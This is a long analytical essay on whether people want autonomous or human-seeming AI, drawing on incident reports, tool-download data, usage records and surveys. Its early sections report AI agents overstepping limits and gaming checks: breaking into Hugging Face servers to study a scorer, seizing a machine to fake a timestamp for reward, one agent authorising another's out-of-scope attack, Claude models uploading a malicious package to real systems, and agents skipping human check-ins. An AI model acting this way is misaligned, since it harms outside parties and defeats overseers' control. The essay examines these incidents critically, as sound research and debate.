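| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
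| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model assigned each agent one main reason, it was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, but the ranking is plausible.

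People had assigned the agents the goal of retrieving the flag through a particular weakness. When that looked impossible, many agents dropped the requirement to use that weakness and kept trying to pass. They tried to learn about the scorer in order to pass, and to break into Hugging Face in order to learn about the scorer. Getting credentials that might be useful later was also an instrumental goal. The agents formed all these subgoals without anyone's approval, so they were highly autonomous, but they could have formed them without having any final goal of their own.

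The best evidence for such an end is that some agents risked their own tasks to help others. An agent could observe the scorer only by submitting its answer, which ended its run. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the message board when scoring began. The program might interfere with the scoring and make the agent that installed it fail its task, and that agent would never see the result. Several agents near the end of their budgets installed one anyway. The agent that proposed the idea decided the risk to its own task was too high and deleted its copy.

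In another case, agents urged a peer that still had a very large budget to end its run early for an experiment. It hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This agent was already poisoned, so it mistakenly believed it was giving up very little. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for anything that might be useful to the group.

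Nobody told these agents to help hundreds of others cheat. But a trick that worked for every task would also have helped the agent that found it, at least until it submitted its answer. Training is another likely source of the behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents using an official messaging tool. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that in rare cases agents without this tool improvised their own channels during training, and that training then reinforced the habit. The more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing rose sharply over one training run that contributed to the main model.

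Training had also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had far more power over the computer than it should have, used this to take control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward.

The tendency to help other agents therefore resembles the travel assistant's habit of pushing bookings. Nobody intended it, but rewards in training could explain it, so it is weak evidence that the agents chose a goal for themselves. This explanation comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in finding a cause it can fix. The outside investigators couldn't check it because their agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

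Agents also took goals from one another. One wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused to wait for permission. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

### Competing interpretations

In the transcripts, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and many others acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. This contradicts the first half of the claim in a Fortune (2026) article, published in July before the full reports came out, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 that had already been active on the message board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in.

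The economist Brad DeLong sees the attack as a search that the scaffold kept going, with no malice or mind behind it. Most of the evidence fits his view that there was no malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found a great deal of reasoning about fooling the automated scorer and very little about fooling people, though one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics. But an agent can do serious damage without malice, and many of these agents carried on after writing that they shouldn't.

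Some evidence supports the idea that the scaffold was responsible. When OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym tests with the scaffold and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as training went on. Training changes the model's weights, so the tendency must come partly from the model.

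Venkatesh Rao, in an AI-assisted essay for his newsletter, focuses more on the stories the agents told. He compares them to James Thurber's character Walter Mitty, who drives past a hospital and imagines himself as a great surgeon. After reading a paper about scoring, the agents wrote about an imaginary examiner who would study their every move. They organised hundreds of workers around this examiner, with "poisoned" agents, sacrifices and orders to hold or proceed. Rao argues that such language affects what agents do even when it is false, because each agent's next step depends on what it and others have written.

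Rao finds the same habit in people who described the agents as a civilisation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) uses the phrases "built an organization" and "sacrificed their own" about the agents in its headings. Rao would say instead that an agent used its remaining budget on an experiment that could help only later agents, which is what the record supports. He concludes that the agents clearly planned for themselves and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown that they invented an independent final goal.

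Rao's comparison with Mitty is a little unfair to the agents. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, pointed out that the public code for ExploitGym does penalise answers obtained the wrong way. The agents wrongly assumed that OpenAI used the same code. A careful person might have assumed this too, but would probably have checked before attacking another company.

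Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School and writes about using AI, treats AI agency as already a practical matter. On this view, a company whose servers are under attack doesn't need to know whether the attacker has a mind. OpenAI similarly concludes that organisations should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs a person continuously directing it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. This practical interpretation is the easiest to defend because it requires the fewest claims about the agents, but it leaves open what they would do in other circumstances.

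The journalist Ezra Klein and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that the agents didn't check with a person. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting someone, and none did. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some reported problems to the message board instead. One agent asked the message board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, but another agent vetoed the email as social engineering.

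These interpretations are partly compatible, but they would lead one to expect different results if somebody repeated the episode safely with one thing changed. Rao suggests the first two changes in this table:

| Change | If the attacks or sacrifices stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|
| Change what agents believe about the scorer, for example by telling them that only the flag counts | The mistaken story about the scorer was driving them | The agents were after something besides a pass |
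| Share the same facts without words such as "peer" and "collective" | The story about a group was producing the sacrifices | Cooperation doesn't depend on that story |
| Give every agent a quick way to ask a person | The agents lacked a way to check | They don't check even when it is easy |
| Put a different, equally able model in the same scaffold | The first model's training was largely responsible | The scaffold or the task explains more |

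The first change is the most useful test of self-direction. If an agent knows it has passed and still keeps breaking into servers, it has an aim that the assignment doesn't explain, and researchers would have to look for the source of that aim in its training.

Rao also proposes fixing all the security mistakes, giving many agents a safe shared message board and separate difficult tasks, then seeing whether they organise themselves again. If they did, he writes, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm". But nobody can easily run these tests on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and the outside investigators never had access to it.

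### Claude models that reached real systems

Anthropic still had access to the models behind its own incidents, so it could run some experiments of this kind. In July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. It added a fourth incident in September. In all four, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the tests connected. Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

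In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.

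An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and immediately stopped the attack it was carrying out. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the restraint one would want, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

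Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, saying that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the surrounding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The evidence was therefore clear enough for the model to read correctly, but during the task the model tended to interpret it in whatever way let the task continue. Somewhat clearer evidence hardly changed what the model did, as the UK institute also found when it replayed the attack on a programmer. The model stopped only when it had unambiguous proof that the internet was real.

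The motives in the Hugging Face table also come from what agents wrote, and nobody has been able to test them in this way. Still, both sets of incidents involved cybersecurity exercises and models that pursued a task recklessly. OpenAI's agents often admitted that they were breaking the rules, whereas Mythos 5 explained away the reasons to stop. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so its cases are clearer examples of autonomy without self-direction.

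### Moltbook and its human owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed to offer much more dramatic evidence. Agents posted about their own consciousness, founded a religion and complained about humans. People were only supposed to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that lets a language model use its owner's computer and wakes it at regular intervals to check for things to do.

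The owners had a great deal of influence because they set up the agents, could write descriptions of their personalities, and could tell them what to post. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned some 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 each. It also found that the site could not check whether an account belonged to an AI.

The researcher Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the activity was independent. OpenClaw wakes agents regularly, so an agent left alone tends to post at even intervals, and an owner who steps in disrupts that pattern. Li traced six of the phenomena that had attracted the most attention and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human intervention, one was mixed, and two came from accounts with too few posts to judge. This method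 may underestimate the human contribution, because an agent can post at regular intervals about a religion that its owner invented.

Much of the apparent independence on Moltbook came from people. The agents' messages at OpenAI, mostly terse notes about flags and servers, are far better evidence of what agents do by themselves. No person was prompting the agents as they worked, and investigators could match almost any message to the agent that wrote it and see what that agent did next.

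### What the case reports leave out

Case reports can show that something happens, but they are poor evidence of how often. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. That number depends on what the company looked for, found and chose to publish. Incident reports also leave out agents that conclude their task is impossible and stop.

The settings were also unusual. These were hacking tests with the normal cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Some of OpenAI's agents had far larger budgets than its customers can buy, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. Impossible tasks mattered even more. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. This means that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved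 one:

(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47

An agent booking flights will seldom face such conditions, though it will sometimes meet a task that can't be done.

Even when all the runs have been counted, it is hard to know which to include when calculating an incident rate. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because most of those transcripts gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident with no legitimate solution, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 per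 cent of the time.

Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, because there was far too much material for three people to read in six days. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The investigation covered only the dates OpenAI set and seven questions the two sides agreed on, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

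METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such logs would reduce selection bias. To estimate how often agents behave this way, researchers would also need to know how many agents faced an impossible task and had a way to cheat, but gave up or asked for help instead.

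## Demand for AI that works on its own: developers' aims, usage records and worker surveys

No customer asked for the attack on Hugging Face, which fits Stross's view that almost nobody wants self-directed AI. People may still want autonomous AI, though. For example, a traveller may be tired of approving each search but still want to decide whether to go to Lisbon.

### What developers say they want to build

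In its charter, published in 2018, a few months after Stross's talk, OpenAI committed to trying to build AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". So at least one well-funded developer wanted autonomy. The definition doesn't require a system to have aims of its own, since most such work is valuable because somebody else wants it done.

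Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps the mission but leaves out the phrase about autonomous systems, and mentions autonomy only for OpenAI's users. This is probably a change of tone more than of plan. In another statement, OpenAI predicts that within a few years AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress, and expects people's long-term role to include "deciding what is worth doing". People would then choose the goals, and AI would have a great deal of freedom in how to pursue them.

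Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous.

Microsoft puts more weight on control. Its draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in September 2026, ranks human control above autonomy. Under the code, models could never resist correction or shutdown, and any breach would count as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). An agent that got the traveller to Lisbon by breaking into an airline's server would therefore have failed. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said that Microsoft would train its models on the code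 after a period of public comment. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027. It is therefore too early to know whether the code works.

Suleyman had already said that his version of superintelligence must not have total autonomy, the capacity to improve itself or the ability to set its own goals, according to *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*. The ban on setting its own goals rules out self-direction, but ruling out only *total* autonomy leaves plenty of room for agents. TechRadar reports that Microsoft's new models include one designed for writing code on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their projects.

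Microsoft is still warier of autonomy than OpenAI is in its charter. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft lists "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, among the high-risk capabilities it tracks, alongside others such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's charter includes much the same ability in its definition of success.

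### Tools that read and tools that act

Companies write statements of principle partly for regulators and recruits, so what people install is better evidence of what they want. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 software tools that developers have published for agents to use.

These tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024. Before an agent can use a calendar or a shop, somebody has to write software that connects the two. Under the standard, a developer writes this software once, as a small program called an MCP server, and many agents can use it. Each server offers one or more tools, such as "search for tickets" or "send an email".

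Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, searched GitHub and a public registry for these servers. He found 73,338 candidates and kept 19,388 after removing documentation, unrelated code and servers that didn't clearly describe their tools. A language model then sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time.

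| What the tool does | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Searches for tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses | Works through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Acts | Sends cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers had published more tools for reading than for acting, but users came to download action tools far more often. Their share of downloads rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21 to 71 per cent. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

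Downloads of tools that only read or analyse also grew. Monthly downloads of all tools rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If tools that only read or analyse made up 35 per cent of the February 2026 total, they had about 4.9 million downloads, some 60 times the total for all tools 13 months earlier.

The number of servers that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, according to Stein. Most action tools support work with more moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems. Software and IT servers account for 90 per cent of all downloads.

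Downloads record installations, not use, so Stein had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool that reads a calendar and another that edits it, both count equally, even if agents only use the first. The counts also leave out the ready-made connections inside chatbots. Stein warns that the counts may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what businesses use every day.

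An action tool also does not make an agent autonomous. A travel assistant that can book tickets can still be set up to ask for approval before each booking. Stein cites a survey of people who deploy agents in which 68 per cent typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. The trend he describes is therefore strong evidence that people want AI that can act, but weaker evidence that they want it to act unsupervised.

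The main attraction of OpenClaw, the scaffold behind most of the agents on Moltbook, is that it acts on its own. It began as one developer's weekend project in November 2025. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that by 3 March 2026 it had 250,829 stars on GitHub, more than any other software project there. By late April it had over 360,000. A star is a free bookmark, and Li and colleagues caution against treating stars as adoption by businesses. The stars do show that curiosity about such agents extends well beyond academic cognitive science.

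### How long people leave an agent alone

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings, so its usage records are a good place to see how much autonomy people choose to give an agent. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

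The experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is the work between one human message and the next.) They seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching for problems. Some of the difference may arise because people who keep using a coding agent for 750 sessions probably liked delegating to begin with.

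The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The increase was smooth, whereas it should have jumped at each model release if better models had caused it. Anthropic concludes that users were gradually trusting the agent with more, and that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

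Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was less common for the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest (87 per cent), perhaps because people don't want to approve every step of a complex task such as writing a compiler. Claude made all these judgements from limited context, which excluded any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

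In ordinary chat, delegation to AI has not risen steadily. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which people handed over a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent. By November, Anthropic found that collaborative conversations were again more common than automated ones, at 52 per cent to 45. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, puts the collaborative share for February 2026 at 53 per cent. Anthropic says businesses that connect their own software to Claude mostly use it in automated ways, although PPC Land reports a sharp fall in automation there too.

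Anthropic's label "automated" is misleading here because it covers any request that needs little further input, including "translate this document". A system that translates a document and returns it is Tool AI, no matter how little the user contributes.

Anthropic (2026) compared how people used Claude to produce blog posts and articles in different products. The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products but only one human prompt in Claude Code, though the requests were similar. Across tasks generally, Claude had more freedom in Claude Code even when the same model did the work. People who want to hand over a whole job may be leaving chat for a product that makes this easy. If so, chat records understate the demand for agents.

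### What workers want to hand over

Users of a coding agent have already decided that they want one. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much broader group, asking 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. They also asked 52 AI experts what agents could do. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an agent to do it for them.

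The average rating favoured automation for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1 per cent of tasks.

The Stanford group also asked how much human involvement workers wanted, using a five-level scale:

1. The agent does the task alone.
2. It needs a little human input at key points.
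3. Worker and agent are equal partners.
4. The agent needs substantial human input.
5. It can't work without continuous human involvement.

Equal partnership was the most commonly preferred level in 47 of the 104 occupations. On 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers wanted a larger human role than the experts thought necessary. The two sets of answers are consistent if people want to get rid of particular chores but stay involved in the rest of the job.

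The survey dates from early 2025, when many of the workers had probably never used an agent and would have had to imagine one. Anthropic's survey of April 2026 linked the answers of about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. These people had experience of using AI, but they were much less typical of workers in general. About 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, and only 12 per cent were women.

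Over half of respondents hoped that in ten years, in an economy shaped by AI, they would be working with AI on something meaningful. Just over half wanted it to automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Since both groups were majorities, some people must have wanted both, much as in the Stanford survey. Those who delegated the most were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, perhaps because delegating had served them well or because optimists delegate more. Anthropic found that accounting for how long people had used Claude made little difference to this pattern, but that is only a partial test of these explanations.

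### Why employers may want more autonomy than workers do

Workers don't usually decide what their company buys. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the Stanford survey, argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that employers have too much reason to choose machines that replace workers over machines that help workers. He distinguishes automation, where a machine does what a worker already does, from augmentation, where it lets people do things they couldn't do before. Both can raise output, but augmentation keeps people's labour valuable.

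Employers favour automation partly because it is convenient. A manager can swap a machine into an existing process one task at a time, whereas new kinds of work require the firm to rethink the process. Taxes also favour automation. An American employer who pays a clerk $50,000 owes another 7.65 per cent, or $3,825, in payroll tax, so software that did the same job could cost up to $3,825 more than the clerk's salary and still be cheaper, even before counting health insurance. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and with it the political influence they would need to change the incentives.

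Evidence from companies that use agents partly supports this. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They reported few layoffs but less hiring, which suggests that agents are taking work that new employees would have done. However, the companies also said that their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. If so, the easy swap of AI for workers that Brynjolfsson worries about may not be the most profitable way to use it. Anthropic interviewed only its own paying customers, so the findings leave out firms that tried agents and gave up.

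Anthropic has gone much further in its own use of agents. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for a person caused 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions. Branwen expected such delays to push people from tools to agents. An AI developer is not a typical employer, but any firm that ran this many agents would face the same choice between reading less of their output and getting less done.

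Investment is weaker evidence of demand than any of this, because money put into data centres or agent start-ups reflects what investors expect customers to want later. Altman concedes that OpenAI looks odd for "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and attributes the spending to the company's belief in future prosperity. Investors can also misjudge what people want. When Shao and colleagues matched companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey, 41 per cent of the matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate. Those start-ups may still succeed, since their customers are employers, but their funding is not a reliable guide to what workers want.

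Repeated use is better evidence, because it shows that people tried the product and came back. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it. People were also giving the agent more valuable work after months of experience with it. The estimated value of the average task, based on what a freelancer would charge, rose by 27 per cent from October 2025 to April 2026.

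### Who decides what, and who decides how

The same study contains the most direct evidence on whether customers want an agent to choose its own goals. Anthropic had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

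In sessions with Claude, people made on average about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. For example, an accountant who has never programmed might want a script to check the monthly accounts. She would decide which rules the script must enforce and notice when it mishandles a payment at the end of the month, while Claude would choose the commands and write the code. Many sessions divide up roughly like this.

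People who knew their subject well also got more work out of each instruction. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. Knowing exactly what they wanted seems to have let experts leave more of the work to the agent, so users can keep close control over the goal without supervising every step.

Claude still made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions. Some of these were about means, such as which approach to take, but deciding what counts as finished is closer to choosing an end. Claude also did the most between human messages, about 16 actions at a time, in the sessions where it made most of the planning decisions. The study leaves out sessions without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use. People may well hand over more of the planning in those sessions.

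Demand is therefore strong, at least in software, for AI that decides how to carry out a task, and Stross was wrong if he meant that hardly anybody wants AI to act without approval. But nothing in these records or surveys shows buyers asking for AI that chooses its own goals, so his claim holds up well if that is what he meant. Microsoft wants to forbid such AI, OpenAI reserves the choice of goals for people, and workers want partnership even with agents that don't choose their own goals. Companion chatbots are a different market, and their users may want something more like a person.

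The distinction is hardest to maintain when the instructions are vague. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit were among the most autonomous uses that Anthropic found in February. An owner who asks for profit sets the goal but leaves the agent to decide what to buy, when to sell and how much risk to take. If the agent started to pursue another goal, the owner might take a long time to notice, because almost any trade can look like part of a plan to make money.

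## Demand for AI that seems human: surveys, sales and experiments

Stross's joke about the sofa was only about AI with needs of its own. Companion chatbots seem to be the best evidence against it, but their users could instead want a human manner or company. A travel assistant has a human manner if it writes "I'm sorry, that must be frustrating" when a flight sells out. It offers company if it also asks in the evening how the trip went and remembers the answer a week later. It has needs of its own if it won't look for flights because it would rather have a quiet day.

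Demand for AI that sounds human is hard to measure because buyers have little choice. LLMs sound human by default because they learn from human writing. Someone who uses a chatty assistant to convert recipes may enjoy the chat or just put up with it.

### How much of the talk is companionship

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper from OpenAI and the National Bureau of Economic Research, sorted users' messages by topic. According to a summary from United Nations University, 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent involved games or role-play. A *Harvard Business Review* article that year had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it relied on posts in online forums, where people with strong feelings about a chatbot are more likely to post.

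A small share of messages can still involve a great many people, because ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day:

(1.9% + 0.4%) × 2.5 billion = 57.5 million messages a day

That is about 400 million messages a week. If the people who sent them averaged ten each, there were 40 million such users, or nearly 6 per cent of the 700 million weekly users that Silicon Canals gives for July 2025. If they averaged 100 each, there were four million. We can't tell from the published shares which estimate is closer.

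Sorting by topic also misses people who talk about ordinary things for company, because a lonely user who asks about soup is counted under cooking. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) instead sorted conversation turns by the role people gave the chatbot. The chatbot was an adviser in 47.6 per cent of turns, an assistant in 38.1 per cent and a companion in 14.2 per cent, and the companion role became more common over time.

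The companion share was 35.2 per cent in spoken conversations and 13.7 per cent in others. A voice may lead people to treat ChatGPT as company, or people who want company may choose to speak. Speech can't explain much of the overall companion share, since these percentages imply that only about 2 per cent of turns were spoken. The participants may also have differed from typical users, so the gap between the two estimates of companionship, 2 and 14 per cent, may not be entirely due to the method of counting. Both estimates make companionship a minority use of a general assistant, and neither covers apps sold mainly for companionship.

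### What surveys count as a companion

The most widely quoted survey of teenagers comes from Common Sense Media, an American children's media charity, which called companion use "mainstream teen behavior" in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). According to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from CSBA, California's association of school boards, 72 per cent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried AI companions and 52 per cent were regular users, though "regular" meant only a few times a month or more. Thirteen per cent used them daily.

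The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), this could include ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. The report's author, Michael Robb, told Education Week (2025) that some of the 1,060 respondents might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought a lot of children were using companions. The daily figure is probably the most reliable measure of strong demand, because teenagers may try a companion once only out of curiosity. About a third of the teenagers who used companions had felt uncomfortable with something a bot had said or done.

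A newer survey by Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 use AI, and nearly a quarter use it every day. These figures cover every kind of AI use, including homework help, so comparing them with the 72 per cent does not show that AI companionship has grown.

Adults report less companion use. In a July 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 16 per cent of American adults, and a quarter of those under 30, said they had used AI for companionship. Using a broader question, the UK AI Security Institute found for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily.

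People may also believe that a chatbot has a mind without wanting it to have one. In a University of Waterloo survey of 300 Americans, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), 67 per cent attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Frequent users were more likely to do so, but they may have used it for practical help, such as with spreadsheets, rather than because it seemed conscious.

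### Imaginary needs

Many companion users ask for characters with strong wills. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studied Character.AI, a service where people create chatbots and talk to those made by others. Most of the chatbots were either openly intimate or suggested that intimacy was possible, and only 5 per cent of the popular ones described a clearly non-intimate relationship. One of these non-intimate chatbots, a "happy awkward family that gets in weird situations", had over 35 million interactions. A user wrote that bonding with chatbots that acted as parents made them feel "a little healthier and more well".

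Users sometimes want a character who resists them. In a conversation that a participant shared with researchers for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the user played a parent with authority and the chatbot played a rebellious child, as the user had asked. But if the chatbot had refused to play because it was tired of the story, most users would have reported a fault.

Such customers are a problem for the literal version of Stross's argument, in which buyers have no use for a machine with human moods. They will pay for moods, including sulks, as long as they choose the moods and can close the app. They want fiction about a being with needs, which an LLM can produce whether or not it has needs itself. This demand gives developers a reason to make LLMs better at playing such characters, but hardly any reason to build a machine that prefers its own plans to its customer's.

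### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the previous default model, from ChatGPT without notice. This unintentionally tested how much people valued GPT-4o's manner. Most users who complained had just received a more capable model for the same price, but many were furious or grieving. One told Altman on Reddit that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

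Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers and did so within days. He conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI then adjusted GPT-5 to make it warmer.

This is better evidence than a survey answer, because people were asking for a less capable product and some were willing to pay for it. But they complained for different reasons. Some missed a friend, others preferred GPT-4o's style for writing fiction, and others had built working routines around the way it responded. Office workers also protest when a spreadsheet program's buttons are moved, so protest alone doesn't show emotional attachment.

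OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to give newer models more warmth and adjustable styles. The 0.1 per cent understates the attachment, because people on the free plan couldn't choose GPT-4o, and it could still represent several hundred thousand people. Strong attachment to GPT-4o was therefore rare among ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI evidently thought enough of them wanted warmth to make it a feature of later models.

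### The fall of Character.AI

Character.AI is a better test of whether companionship makes money, since it sold little else. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched it in 2021. According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), it reached a valuation of $1 billion in little more than a year, after raising $150 million. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

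Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) passes on figures that the news site 404 Media found in the chief executive's court declaration. Dividing the 2026 total for computing by eight months gives the third row:

| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Subscriptions, at their peak | $2.8 million |
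| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | $5.3 million |

Character.ai had cut its computing costs by about half, partly by adapting other developers' open models instead of building its own. Salaries and benefits cost about $2.5 million a month in 2026. Even if revenue had stayed at its peak, computing and staff costs alone would have left a loss of about $4 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports the company's own admission, which these figures support, that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

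In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed an intimate relationship with one of its chatbots. Other families also sued, some alleging that chatbots had encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. Early in 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases. By then it had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, leaving them only one-off stories and videos.

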